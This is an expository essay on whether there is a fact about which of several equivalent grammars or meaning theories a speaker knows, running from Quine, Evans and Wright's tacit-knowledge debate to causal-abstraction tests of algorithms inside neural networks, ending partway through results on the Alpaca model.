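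In a well-known 1990 example, Bock and Helga Loebell found that "The wealthy widow drove an old Mercedes to the church" primed sentences like "The girl gave a book to the boy" as strongly as a sentence about giving did, although it doesn't describe giving. "Susan brought a book to study" did not prime them, although it resembles "Susan brought a book to Stella" in its words and rhythm. This is evidence against any grammar that gives the "drove" and "gave" sentences unrelated structures, or puts "to study" and "to Stella" in one category. Bock and Loebell also found that sentences such as "The 747 was landing by the control tower" primed passives, but Jayden Ziegler and colleagues reported in 2019 that this effect disappeared when the prime did not share the words "was" and "by" with a passive.

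Priming shows which sentences share a structure, but not directly what the structure is. For example, the three equivalent grammars group "leave Boston in the morning" differently, but each can treat "drove an old Mercedes to the church" and "gave a book to the boy" as sharing a structure, so all three predict that one will prime the other. To distinguish the grammars, an experimenter needs two sentences that share a structure under one grammar but not under another, and a theory of which shared parts cause priming.

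Johnson and Lepore distinguish two ways to read Quine's demand for evidence. On the first, he is asking how there *could* be evidence for one equivalent grammar over another, and a fanciful case is enough to answer him, such as speakers who write down their grammar under hypnosis. On the second, he is asking whether there *is* such evidence. The click and priming experiments answer the first question much better than the hypnosis case does, and they fit Quine's concession that other dispositions might matter. They do less to answer the second, because the results above mostly rule out grammars that few linguists would have defended.

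### Anderson's mimicry argument

A more general worry is that no behavioural evidence could settle such questions. Anderson, who had criticised the click experiments, made this argument in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978). Psychologists were then debating whether people store mental images in a picture-like form or as descriptions. Anderson pointed out that a theory of how images are stored predicts behaviour only when combined with a theory of the processes that operate on them, and a theorist who changes the first can change the second to keep the same predictions.

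Let f be a one-to-one function that gives every internal state a new code. No two states get the same code, so the inverse function f⁻¹ can always recover the original. Now replace each process g with f∘g∘f⁻¹, which, read from right to left, means decode the state, apply g, and encode the result. If a process h follows g, the new processes combine like this:

```
(f∘h∘f⁻¹) ∘ (f∘g∘f⁻¹) = f∘h∘g∘f⁻¹
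```

The f⁻¹ and f in the middle cancel. If the system also encodes its input with f and decodes its final state with f⁻¹, the remaining two cancel as well, so the output for each input is unchanged.

The left-first calculator stores 11 for the input 8, 3, 2. If f doubles the stored sum, the new calculator stores 22. Its next process halves the stored number, adds 2 and doubles the result, which amounts to adding 4 and gives 26. The calculator then halves 26 to give the answer, 13. The two calculators always give the same answers, and both still add the first two numbers first, so doubling changes the code but not the grouping.

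Whether recoding can also change the grouping depends on what the calculator remembers. Suppose it keeps only the sum and the third number. Then 8, 3, 2 and 7, 4, 2 both leave it holding 11 and 2, whereas a right-first calculator holds 8 and 5 in one case and 7 and 6 in the other. No function can turn one state into two, so no recoding turns this left-first calculator into a right-first one. Suppose instead that it also keeps the second number. It then holds x + y, y and z, and f can subtract the second entry from the first and add the third entry to the second:

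| Input | Left-first holds (x + y, y, z) | After recoding (x, y + z, z) | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 2 | 11, 3, 2 | 8, 5, 2 | 13 |
| 7, 4, 2 | 11, 4, 2 | 7, 6, 2 | 13 |

The left-first calculator finishes by adding its first and third entries. After recoding, its entries are 8, 5 and 2, so it has to compute 11 as 8 + 5 − 2 and then add 2. Subtracting 2 and adding it again has no effect, so the last step is just 8 + 5, as in the right-first algorithm. A system that discards no information can therefore be described as following either algorithm, if any code is allowed. A 2025 theorem about neural networks resembles this argument.

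### Timing and the brain

Zenon Pylyshyn and Frederick Hayes-Roth published replies to Anderson in 1979. Pylyshyn wanted a psychological model to match the steps a person takes as well as the person's answers. A process that decodes, calculates and encodes again does more work than the process it imitates, which should show in how long people take, especially as problems get harder. In a 1988 talk, *Rules and Representations*, Pylyshyn credited Chomsky with bringing back scientific realism.

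Anderson replied that the replacement need not go through those stages one by one. It might be a single operation that takes as long as the original, as in the addition example, where one addition replaces another. So timing can distinguish the original from the replacement only with some assumption about which operations are basic and how long each takes.

With such assumptions, timing can be quite informative about the order in which people add. Suppose an experimenter shows someone the numbers 8 and 3, and a second later the number 2. Someone adding from the left can use the delay to work out 11, while someone adding from the right has to wait for the 2 before adding anything. If the head start makes people faster after the last number appears, they were probably adding from the left. Someone who thinks people add from the right could reply that they add from the left only when the numbers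 arrive in that order. Experimenters could test that reply too, but each test would need its own assumption about what stays constant between tasks.

Anderson accepted that decisive physiological data could settle questions that behavioural data leave open. This is easy to imagine for the calculator that keeps only the sum and the third number, where an investigator would look for a state that is the same after 8 + 3 as after 7 + 4. The calculator that also keeps the second number is a harder case, because both x + y and y + z can be worked out from its memory. An investigator has to decide which physical quantities count as the stored sum before a measurement can favour either algorithm, and the same would be true of recordings from a human brain.

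Physical differences can also be irrelevant to the choice of grammar. Johnson and Lepore adopt George's distinction between a grammar, the mental state of knowing it, and the physical state that realises that knowledge. A grammar is an abstract object, so only the states can cause anything. Two speakers might know the same grammar through different physical states, just as two calculators can store the same sum in different codes, one as 11 and the other as 22. To use the brain as evidence for one grammar, a linguist would need to say which physical differences matter and which are only differences in code.

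## Evans's answer of 1981 and the objections to it

In *Reply: Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), the philosopher Gareth Evans offered a way to decide which physical differences between speakers matter. On his account, what matters about a brain state is which sentences it helps the speaker understand, not what it consists of or what code it stores information in.

Evans wrote about theories of meaning rather than grammars. In the tradition that the American philosopher Donald Davidson began, such a theory has a finite list of axioms about words and ways of combining them, from which one can derive the conditions under which each sentence of the language is true. Philosophers hoped this would explain how speakers with finite abilities can understand a potential infinity of sentences, learn a language in a finite time, and understand sentences they have never met (Crispin Wright,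 *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, 1986). But different axioms can yield the same conditions for every sentence, so Quine's question comes up again. What would make it true that a speaker tacitly knows one set of axioms and not the other?

### A language with a hundred sentences

Evans's example is a tiny language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). A sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 10 × 10 = 100 sentences. Let "a" stand for John and "b" for Harry, and let "F" mean bald and "G" mean happy. The theory T1 has one axiom for each sentence:

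```
T1:  "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.
     "Gb" is true if and only if Harry is happy.
     "Fb" is true if and only if Harry is bald.
     (and 97 more)
```

The theory T2 has twenty-one axioms, ten for names, ten for predicates and one for putting them together:

```
T2:  "a" denotes John.                                (ten like this)
     An object satisfies "F" if and only if it is bald.   (ten like this)
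     A sentence that joins a predicate to a name is true if and
     only if the object the name denotes satisfies the predicate.
```

All one hundred of T1's axioms can be derived in T2. By T2's last axiom, "Fa" is true if and only if the object that "a" denotes satisfies "F". By the name axiom, "a" denotes John, and by the predicate axiom, an object satisfies "F" if and only if it is bald. So "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald, which is T1's axiom for "Fa". The same steps produce the other ninety-nine.

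Nobody would consider a theory like T1 for English, because the list would never end, but it is a real possibility for a language of a hundred sentences. A tourist can memorize a hundred phrases from a phrasebook without knowing what any of the words mean. Someone who had learned Evans's language that way would understand the same sentences as someone who had learned the words, and in the same way.

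### Why tacit knowledge is not belief

One could say that the second speaker unconsciously believes the axioms of T2, while the phrasebook speaker believes only those of T1. Wright attributes a view of this kind to the philosopher Michael Dummett, who used the word "knowledge" literally. Evans used an argument about a rat to reject this view.

The rat has eaten something poisonous, fallen ill, and now avoids that food. Saying that it believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that it was ill and now avoids the food, because avoiding the food is all it ever does. In Wright's telling, a person with that belief might avoid the food, keep it away from the family or feed it to them, take small daily doses to build up resistance, or take a moderate dose to get out of an obligation, depending on what else the person believes and wants. Wright remarks that things would look different if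 the rat carried some of the food to a rival's feeding place or slipped it into the experimenter's tea.

A speaker who knows that "Fa" is true if John is bald can use this knowledge to inform someone, to lie, or to decide to keep quiet. But in someone who has never thought about it, the supposed belief that "a" denotes John only helps the speaker understand sentences that contain "a". Nobody can say what different desire would lead the speaker to use it for something else. In Evans's words, the state is "inferentially insulated from the rest of the subject's thoughts and beliefs". The speaker also does not need the concepts, such as denotation, that a theorist uses to describe the state.

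John Campbell objected that some ordinary knowledge also seems to have few uses, such as knowledge of the plot structure of *Bleak House*. Wright answered that the number of uses isn't the issue. People who know the plot can tell it, misreport it or withhold it, depending on what they want, and people who explicitly know what a name denotes can do the same with that knowledge. Wright also asked whether speakers might *intend* to conform to the axioms rather than believe them. He doubted this too, because people carry out an intention by whatever means they think will work, and sometimes they try and fail. It is hard to see what a misguided attempt to conform to the axiom for "a" would be.

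Evans argues that the state for "a" cannot combine with other beliefs and desires, so if speakers have "tacit knowledge" of T2, the phrase must refer to something other than an ordinary attitude to the axioms. The argument does not depend on the states being unconscious, since Evans would presumably have allowed unconscious beliefs, provided that they could combine in this way.

### Twenty states

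Evans proposed that tacit knowledge of T2 is a set of dispositions, one for each word. His definition for the name "a", put into plainer words, is this:

```
A speaker tacitly knows that "a" denotes John if and only if the
speaker has a disposition such that, for every predicate and property:

   if    the speaker tacitly knows that an object satisfies the
         predicate just when it has the property,
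   and   the speaker hears the predicate joined to "a",
   then  the speaker judges that the utterance is true just when
         John has the property.
```

The definition for a predicate is the same with the roles exchanged, so it refers to what the speaker would do with the predicate given tacit knowledge of various names.

If having a disposition only meant that such a conditional is true, the definition would not separate the two speakers. The phrasebook speaker also judges, on hearing "Fa", that the utterance is true just when John is bald, and does the same for every other predicate. Evans therefore used "disposition" in what he called a "full-blooded" sense. To ascribe a disposition in this sense is to claim that an underlying state causes the responses. The phrasebook speaker has ten separate states, one for each sentence with "a", and so has no single state that causes the right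 response to all ten.

On Evans's account, a speaker tacitly knows T2 if the speaker has twenty states, one for each word, and the states for a sentence's two words are both part of the causal explanation of the speaker's response to it. Each state then helps explain the responses to the ten sentences that contain its word. A speaker who tacitly knows T1 has a hundred states, each of which explains the response to one sentence.

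### What each theory predicts about loss and learning

A ten-by-ten grid of sentences, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate, shows the criterion's consequences. A T2 speaker who loses the state for "a" loses the ten sentences in the row for "a". A speaker who loses the states for both "a" and "F" loses a row and a column, which is 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 sentences because "Fa" lies in both.

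| States the speaker loses | Sentences lost under T2 | Sentences lost if a T1 speaker loses as many states |
|---|---|---|
| One name | 10 | 1 |
| One name and one predicate | 19 | 2 |
| Two names | 20 | 2 |
| Three names and two predicates | 44 | 5 |

A T1 speaker could also lose exactly the ten sentences with "a" if ten separate states failed. But of the roughly 17 trillion ways to choose ten sentences out of a hundred, only twenty form a complete row or column. If ten of a T1 speaker's states failed at random, the chance of losing a full row or column would be about one in 870 billion. So a single patient who lost one full row and nothing else would be strong evidence against T1, unless something made the states in a row likely to fail together.

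Evans also pointed to how people learn. Suppose a learner has heard the ten sentences with "a" and the ten with "F". That makes nineteen sentences, since "Fa" is in both groups, and they include every word at least once. A learner acquiring T2 can compare these sentences, work out what each word contributes, and understand the other eighty-one on first hearing, while a learner acquiring T1 understands only the nineteen already heard.

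Learning is in one respect weaker evidence than loss, because a learner might use the parts of sentences to work out what new ones mean and then store each result separately, as a pupil might work out a multiplication table and then memorize it. This learner would learn as T2 predicts but forget as T1 predicts. Evans's criterion concerns what explains the speaker's responses now, so the learner would tacitly know T1, despite having learned the language word by word.

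Evans thought that a satisfactory account of the neurophysiology would decide the matter. Wright thought this was backwards, because evidence about learning and loss would determine which neurophysiological account we accept. He also noted that it isn't clear when two neurophysiological states count as the same state. Wright is probably right about the order of discovery. To find the state for "a" in a brain, an investigator would look for something common to the ten sentences with "a" and whose removal disrupts those ten.

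The proposal meets Quine's demand for a link with observable dispositions. A T1 speaker and a T2 speaker respond identically to all hundred sentences as long as nothing changes, but differently after an injury or halfway through learning, and injuries are observable circumstances just as questions are. The proposal also addresses both readings of Quine's challenge, since the causal structure is the fact that makes one theory right and the patterns of learning and loss are evidence for that structure. It does not require speakers to be able to state the axioms.

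### A list with a note about causes

Wright accepted that evidence of this kind would be highly significant, but he asked why it should favour T2. Someone could keep T1 and add a note that a single neurophysiological state helps to explain the speaker's competence with every sentence that contains "a", that another does so for "b", and so on. T1 with this note yields the same predictions about loss of competence as T2. Describing the causes of a speaker's abilities therefore does not seem to require axioms about what words denote.

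*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), an essay on the blog In the Space of Reasons, also attributes to Wright a related complaint, that the causal pattern might show only a sensitivity to the shapes of words. The essay reports a reply by the philosopher Alexander Miller, who holds that if we accept a theory only if it yields the right meanings for sentences, it is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms mention.

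A more direct reply is based on new words. Suppose the speaker learns an eleventh predicate, "P", by hearing "Pb" and gathering that it is true just when Harry is tall. The speaker then hears "Pa" for the first time. T2, with one new axiom for "P", entails that "Pa" is true just when John is tall, so we can predict that the speaker will understand it that way. The list with its note lets us predict only that the state for "a" will play some part. To predict that the speaker will think of John, we have to add that this state contributes John to the meaning of any sentence with "a", which restates T2's axiom for "a". Wright could extend the note to cover such cases, but then his theory and T2 would differ only in notation. The objection does show that patterns of loss alone are evidence only about which sentences share a cause, and that we need evidence about new sentences to support the axioms'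 claims about meaning.

Wright also thought that if Evans was right about what theories of meaning describe, philosophers had been building them in an odd way. They had worked on English without any data about how people learn or lose words, relying instead on shared intuitions about meaning and on categories that came, more or less, from the logician Gottlob Frege. Wright admitted that the philosophers might not have noticed the problem.

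He sketched an alternative better suited to armchair work. Homing pigeons find their way back from unfamiliar places, and nobody knows exactly how. A theorist could write a program that takes what a pigeon can sense at a given place and outputs an instruction about what to fly towards. Nobody would infer that pigeons believe the program, but biologists could investigate whether pigeons embody it. Similarly, a philosopher could devise a theory that derives the meaning of any sentence from a description of it, and scientists could find out how speakers embody the theory. On this approach, the states that embody the theory need not correspond one to one with its axioms.

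But an equivalent program would steer the pigeon equally well, and without some requirement of correspondence it is hard to say what would make one of them the pigeon's own. Wright wanted the theory to have a finite base, which excludes endless lists but not the finite T1. He acknowledged that the notion of embodying information urgently needed clarification. In the survey chapter *Tacit Knowledge* (1997), Miller argues that Wright's alternative presupposes the kind of match between theory and causes that it was meant to replace.

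### The twenty-first axiom

T2 has twenty-one axioms, but Evans's criterion mentions only twenty states. Wright explains that this is because Evans's definition of knowing a name already includes the ability to understand the name when it occurs with a predicate. A speaker with the twenty dispositions therefore understands all hundred sentences, and no ability remains for the compositional axiom to describe. Yet without that axiom one cannot derive the meaning of any sentence from T2. Wright concluded that Evans had not given a satisfactory account of what the axioms of T2 describe.

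Martin Davies took up this objection in 1987, in a paper whose subtitle asks whether a five per cent difference can matter. He considered a third theory, T3, which has no separate compositional axiom because each predicate axiom does that work itself:

```
T3:  "a" denotes John.                                  (ten like this)
     A sentence that joins "F" to a name is true if and only if
     the object the name denotes is bald.               (ten like this)
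```

Davies's mirror constraint requires the causal structure in the speaker to mirror the structure of derivations in the theory. In the philosopher Jane Heal's (1994) formulation, tacit knowledge of a theory requires a separate causal element for each of its propositions, and the pattern of causes must duplicate the pattern of logical steps. By this standard, a speaker who knows T2 has twenty-one states. Three contribute to the understanding of each sentence, and one of these contributes to all hundred sentences. A speaker who knows T3 has twenty states, two of which contribute to the understanding of each sentence. Strictly, then, the speaker Evans described knows T3.

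A speaker who lost the twenty-first state, the one for combining words, would understand no sentences at all. Many other injuries would have the same effect, so such a loss is poor evidence that the state exists. Davies looked instead at how speakers revise what they know. Suppose people begin to use the sentences as denials, so that "Fa" comes to mean that John is not bald, and a speaker hears enough examples with "F" and "G" to notice the change. A T2 speaker can revise the state for combining words and will then reinterpret all hundred sentences. A T3 speaker has to revise the predicates one at a time, and from these examples has reason to reinterpret only the twenty sentences with "F" or "G". A T3 speaker might still guess that the other predicates had changed too, so an experimenter would have to distinguish an automatic change from an inference.

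### Losses that mimic a theory

Davies also had to revise his account to deal with a counterexample of his own, which *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* describes. In the counterexample, a speaker's brain stores T1 as a list, in a memory laid out as a ten-by-ten grid with one sentence in each cell. Each cell needs two kinds of nutrient to survive, one supplied along the rows and the other along the columns. Blocking the supply to the row for "a" wipes out the ten sentences with "a", and also blocking the column for "F" brings the total lost to nineteen.

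This speaker has exactly the losses that T2 predicts, and has twenty supply lines, two for each sentence and each serving ten sentences. Yet the brain stores a phrasebook. Davies's diagnosis was that the supply lines are not sensitive to the information in the cells, since they would keep the cells alive whatever the sentences meant. So if "a" comes to denote someone else, the speaker with the grid has to correct ten cells, whereas a speaker with a single state for "a" changes all ten sentences by changing that state.

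The essay questions whether revision closes the gap, since someone might invent a counterpart of the nutrients example for revision too. One candidate is a grid with a mechanism that, whenever one cell in a row changes, corrects the other nine. But the mechanism would have to work out from the new meaning of "Fa" what "Ga" should now mean, which requires separating what "a" contributes from what "F" contributes and carrying the contribution of "a" across the row. The mechanism would then seem to contain the information in T2's axioms, so it is no longer obvious that the speaker has only a phrasebook. The counterexample may therefore be harder to repeat than the essay suggests. The essay's broader objection is that nothing in these accounts connects the states with the speaker's own reasons and concepts, and it concludes that tacit knowledge "isn't any form of knowledge". This matters less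 for Quine's question than it might seem, because a state that functions as a rule might be enough even if "knowledge" is the wrong word for it.

### Defining the states together

Evans defined tacit knowledge of a name by reference to tacit knowledge of predicates, and vice versa. Wright asked why this is not a vicious circle, since someone who doesn't yet understand what it is to have tacit knowledge of a predicate learns nothing from the definition for a name. He compared it with explaining ductility, a metal's capacity to stretch without breaking, by how the metal behaves when it also has certain other properties, and then being unable to explain those properties without mentioning ductility.

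Wright granted that the circularity can be defended in two ways. It reflects something true about words, since understanding a name just is understanding sentences that contain it, given that one understands the rest of each sentence. And a definition may be illuminating even if it couldn't introduce the notion to a beginner. He still wanted a description of each disposition that specifies what it is a disposition to do and when it shows itself.

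The best reply is to define all twenty states at once, a technique that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey:

```
There are states N1 ... N10 and P1 ... P10 such that, for every i and j,
when the speaker hears predicate j joined to name i, states Ni and Pj
together cause the speaker to judge the sentence true under the
conditions that T1 lists for it.
```

This definition mentions only states, utterances, judgements about whole sentences and causes. It doesn't use "tacitly knows", so neither half of it presupposes the other. Each state is then identified by its place in the pattern. The state for "a", for example, is the one that helps to cause the responses to "Fa", "Ga" and the other eight sentences containing "a". The definition isn't circular, but whether it satisfies Wright depends on whether he would accept a description of a disposition that refers to nineteen others.

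A drawback of this reply is that the definition treats names and predicates in exactly the same way and does not require the state for "a" to stand for a person or the state for "F" to stand for a property.

### Names as functions

One can restate T2 so that each predicate contributes a mathematical function and each name contributes its input. It is equally possible to reverse the roles:

In T2, "a" contributes John, and "F" contributes the function that takes a person and returns the claim that this person is bald. Applying that function to John gives the meaning of the sentence "Fa", the claim that John is bald.

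Reversed:  "a" contributes the function that takes a property and returns
               the claim that John has it.
           "F" contributes the property of being bald.
           To get the sentence, apply what "a" contributes to what "F" does.
```

For "Fa", both theories yield the claim that John is bald. In the early 1970s, the logician Richard Montague treated names as the reversed theory does, so that "John" and "every man" could have the same kind of meaning.

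The reversed theory also has ten axioms for names, ten for predicates and one for combining them. It requires the same states as T2, with the same ten sentences for each word, so it predicts the same losses. Under either theory, the learner who has heard nineteen sentences can understand the other eighty-one. Both theories also require a change in only one state if "a" comes to denote Harry, or if sentences turn into denials. The mirror constraint doesn't distinguish T2 from the reversed theory because their derivations have the same shape, with one axiom for the name, one for the predicate and one for the combination.

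One response is that there is no choice to make between the two theories. Each person corresponds to one function of the kind that the reversed theory assigns to names, so the two may be the same theory in different codes, like Anderson's recoded processes or a calculator that stores 22 instead of 11. This response is plausible as long as the language has only those hundred sentences.

It is less plausible if the language grows. Suppose speakers add the word "everyone", so that "F" joined to "everyone" is true if and only if everyone is bald. The reversed theory needs only one more axiom of the kind it already has for names, stating that "everyone" contributes the function that takes a property and returns the claim that everyone has it. In T2 "everyone" cannot be a name, because no single person is bald exactly when everyone is bald, happy exactly when everyone is happy, and so on, so T2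 needs a new kind of axiom. If people learned "everyone" exactly as they learn a new name, that would be some evidence for the reversed theory. But this assumes that an axiom of a familiar kind is easier to learn than one of a new kind, which is a claim about learners that Evans's criterion doesn't supply.

### Sentences with three words

Sentences of two words can be grouped in only one way, so Evans's language does not raise Quine's question about how to divide ABC. The question does arise if we keep the ten names but replace the predicates with ten verbs, such as "likes" and "fears", so that each of the 1,000 sentences consists of a name, a verb and a name. One theory combines the subject with the verb first, so that "John likes" contributes the property of being liked by John, and "John likes Harry" is true if Harry has that property. A rival theory combines the verb with the object first,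 so that "likes Harry" contributes the property of liking Harry, and the sentence is true if John has it.

Each theory has twenty axioms for words and two for combining them. Under both theories, a speaker who loses one verb loses 100 sentences, and a speaker who loses one name loses 190. The name is the subject of 100 sentences and the object of 100, and ten of these sentences have it in both places. Evans's tests for words therefore give the same results whichever way the speaker groups the words.

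The mirror constraint does separate these theories in principle, because their derivations have different intermediate results. One theory derives "John likes Harry" and "John likes Mary" through a shared result, the contribution of "John likes", while the other derives "John likes Harry" and "Jane likes Harry" through the contribution of "likes Harry". But a speaker has such a result only briefly, while working out a sentence, and cannot forget it over the years as one forgets a word. To find out which result occurs, an investigator would have to alter it partway through a sentence and see how the speaker then understood the whole. This experiment is much easier to carry out on an artificial neural network than on a person.

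## Testing for algorithms inside neural networks, 2021 to 2024

Altering an intermediate result inside a network requires a hypothesis about what the result is and where the network stores it. Causal abstraction makes such hypotheses exact by describing both the algorithm and the network as causal models.

### Two causal models and a map between them

A causal model consists of variables and of rules that fix the value of each variable from the values of others. Both ways of adding three numbers X, Y and Z have an intermediate variable S and an output O:

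```
Left-first:     S = X + Y     O = S + Z
Right-first:    S = Y + Z     O = X + S
```

An intervention overrides a variable's rule and sets its value directly. If someone sets S to 20 in the left-first model while Z is 2, the output becomes 22, whatever X and Y are. A neural network is also a causal model, with one variable for each activation, and the rule for each activation is the small calculation that produces it.

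An alignment map connects the algorithm to the network. For each variable of the algorithm, it picks out a part of the network, such as 50 of the 768 numbers in a layer, and specifies which value of the variable each pattern of those numbers stands for. Several patterns may stand for the same value, and the map can ignore much of the network. The map therefore allows for differences in encoding, and can match one calculator's 22 to another's 11.

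The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, under a given map, if two routes always lead to the same result. One route is to intervene on the network, let it finish, and translate the outcome into the algorithm's terms. The other is to translate the intervention first and carry it out on the algorithm:

```
translate(outcome of the intervention on the network)
    = outcome of the translated intervention on the algorithm
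```

The equation has to hold for every input and every intervention that the map can translate. Matching ordinary outputs covers only the case with no intervention. The network may still have many connections that the algorithm lacks. Geiger and colleagues (2021) point out that the activations representing S in left-first addition may vary with the third number, as long as the rest of the calculation does not use that variation.

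### Swapping one sum for another

An experimenter can't write a 5 directly into a trained network, because nobody knows in advance which pattern of activations stands for 5. But if some part of the network holds the sum of the first two numbers, then its activations while the network processes 1, 4, 6 must stand for 5. So in an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations of the chosen part. The experimenter then runs the network on another input, the base, replaces that part's activations with the recorded ones, and lets the calculation finish.

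Take 8, 3, 2 as the base and 1, 4, 6 as the source. Every correct algorithm gives 13 for the base and 11 for the source. After the swap, the output depends on what the overwritten part holds:

| Sum held in the overwritten part | Its value on the source | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| First and second numbers | 5 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Second and third numbers | 10 | 8 + 10 = 18 |
| First and third numbers | 7 | 7 + 3 = 10 |
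| All three numbers | 11 | 11 |

So the swap separates left-first from right-first addition, although their ordinary outputs never differ.

A single pair of inputs can mislead. With 7, 4, 1 as the source, left-first gives 11 + 2 = 13 after the swap and right-first gives 8 + 5 = 13. The two agree whenever the difference between the first and third numbers is the same in the base as in the source, which happens for 6.7 per cent of pairs if the numbers run from 1 to 10. Experimenters therefore use many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, the share of swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output. For an algorithm with one intermediate variable and N possible inputs, the formula is:

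```
IIA = (1/N²) × Σ [ network(b, s) = algorithm(b, s) ]
```

Here network(b, s) is the network's output on base b after a swap from source s, and algorithm(b, s) is the algorithm's output after the matching swap. The square brackets equal 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all pairs of b and s. The thousand possible inputs in the addition task make a million pairs. Experimenters usually test a random sample. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction* that when base and source are the same input, the IIA is the ordinary accuracy of the outputs, because the swap changes nothing.

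Suppose a network stores the sum of the first two numbers in some part and later adds the third. The IIA is 100 per cent if the experimenter takes that part to stand for S in the left-first model, and 6.7 per cent if the experimenter takes it to stand for S in the right-first model. But a perfect score doesn't prove that the network has already added the two numbers there. If the third number is 2 and the part held 8 and 3 side by side, swapping in 1 and 4 would also change the output to 7. To check, one can overwrite only some of the part's contents. If replacing the 8 with 1 and leaving the 3 in place changes the output to 6, the numbers are still separate.

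A network can also give perfect outputs and fail the test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe one that decides whether two statements, p and q, are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

```
H1 = 0.45p + 0.05q
H2 = 0.05p + 0.50q
Answer "true" if H1 + H2 is greater than 1, otherwise "false".
```

If both statements are true the total is 1.05, and otherwise it is at most 0.55, so the answer is always right. The hypothesis is that H1 stands for p and H2 for q. In one swap that fails, both statements are true in the base and only p is true in the source. Since p is true in both, replacing H1's base value with its source value should leave the answer "true". But H1 is 0.45 on the source and H2 is 0.55 on the base, and their total of exactly 1 gives "false". Sixteen pairs of inputs and two variables make 32 swaps, of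 which six fail, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25 per cent.

That score counts against the hypothesis only under this alignment map. H1 and H2 are different mixtures of p and q, and together they determine p and q exactly. A map that first recovered p and q from H1 and H2 would score 100 per cent.

Geiger and colleagues' 2021 paper also tried the test on language. They trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, in pairs full of words like "every", "no" and "not". A network based on the language model BERT got 88.5 per cent of unseen pairs right, and an LSTM, an older design, got 46 per cent. The researchers then took an algorithm that solves the task phrase by phrase, following a tree, and looked for parts of each network that behaved like the algorithm's result for a given phrase. For almost every phrase, BERT matched the algorithm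 on a sizeable share of a thousand examples, and the LSTM on a much smaller share. This comes close to Quine's subject, since the algorithm groups words into constituents, but the researchers tested both networks against the same tree and did not compare rival trees for one network.

They also compared swaps with probes, which are small programs trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. Probes found the relation between the two object phrases in nearly every place tested, while swaps had the right effect in only a few. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but the rest of the network may not use it. In Quine's terms, the quantity may fit the activations without guiding the output.

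### Learning where to look

The early studies tested candidate parts of a network one by one, and each part was a group of whole units. Testing only whole units misses any quantity that a network spreads over many units, as in the example with H1 and H2. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced distributed alignment search to avoid both the one-by-one search and the restriction to whole units.

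"Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations" gives the example of a small network that decides whether two statements are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network adds its two activations, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is above zero. On the base input 0, 1, the activations are −0.34 and 0.94, and the answer is "false". Replacing the first statement's value with its value in the source input 1, 1 should change the answer to "true". The first activation on the source is 0.60, but swapping it in directly gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false". The swap works if each pair of activations is plotted as a point and the axes are turned by 20 degrees. The base then becomes (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), so the new coordinates are the values of the two statements. Replacing the base's first coordinate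 with the source's and turning the axes back gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28, so the result is 0.08 and the answer is "true".

In a real layer there are hundreds or thousands of axes, and nobody knows how to turn them. The method learns it in these steps:

1. Choose an algorithm and a layer of the trained network, and freeze both, so that nothing in either can change.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations. A rotation loses no information, because one can always reverse it.
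3. Assign some of the new coordinates to each intermediate variable of the algorithm, and leave the others unassigned. The coordinates for one variable make up its subspace.
4. Pick a base and a source, carry out the swap on the algorithm, and record its output as the target.
5. Run the network on both inputs, rotate the activations, replace the base's coordinates in the chosen subspace with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish.
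6. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the network's output moves closer to the target, and repeat from step 4 with other pairs.
7. Fix the rotation and measure the IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

Testing on new input pairs matters because a flexible search may fit the particular pairs it trained on. The result tables in *Finding Alignments* give interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on training pairs, so the high scores are weaker evidence than the same scores on new pairs would be.

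The paper's main task takes two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In the first layer of a small network, distributed alignment search reached an IIA of 100 per cent for this algorithm, while searching through groups of whole units reached only 60 per cent. A rival algorithm stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparing to the end. It also solves the task perfectly, but it never scored above 55 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. So the method can fail to find an algorithm in a network even when that algorithm solves the task.

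A second task shows how a perfect score can mislead. The researchers trained BERT to judge sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and found a subspace with an IIA of 100 per cent for the relation between the two words. But a second rotation, applied inside that subspace, split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. BERT was apparently storing the two words together rather than computing their relation. The researchers could not split the small network's equality subspace in the same way, which is good evidence that this network did compute the equality.

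They also ran the search on untrained networks, which had random weights and answered no better than chance. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. They treat this as a check that the method can't build new behaviour out of random structure. It is also a warning that, with a large enough layer, the search can raise IIA even when the network has learned nothing.

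### The Alpaca study

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used a version of the method called Boundless DAS, which also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. They tested it on Alpaca, an openly available language model with about seven billion weights that researchers had trained to follow instructions. Each prompt told Alpaca to say yes if an item cost between two given amounts and no otherwise, and then gave a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85 per cent of the time.

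Each of the four candidate algorithms solves the task perfectly. The baseline in the last column is the approximate IIA with a random rotation in place of the learned one.

| Algorithm | What the swap replaces | Highest IIA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | That check, and whether the price is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
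| Mid-point distance | The mid-point between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits, as one unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

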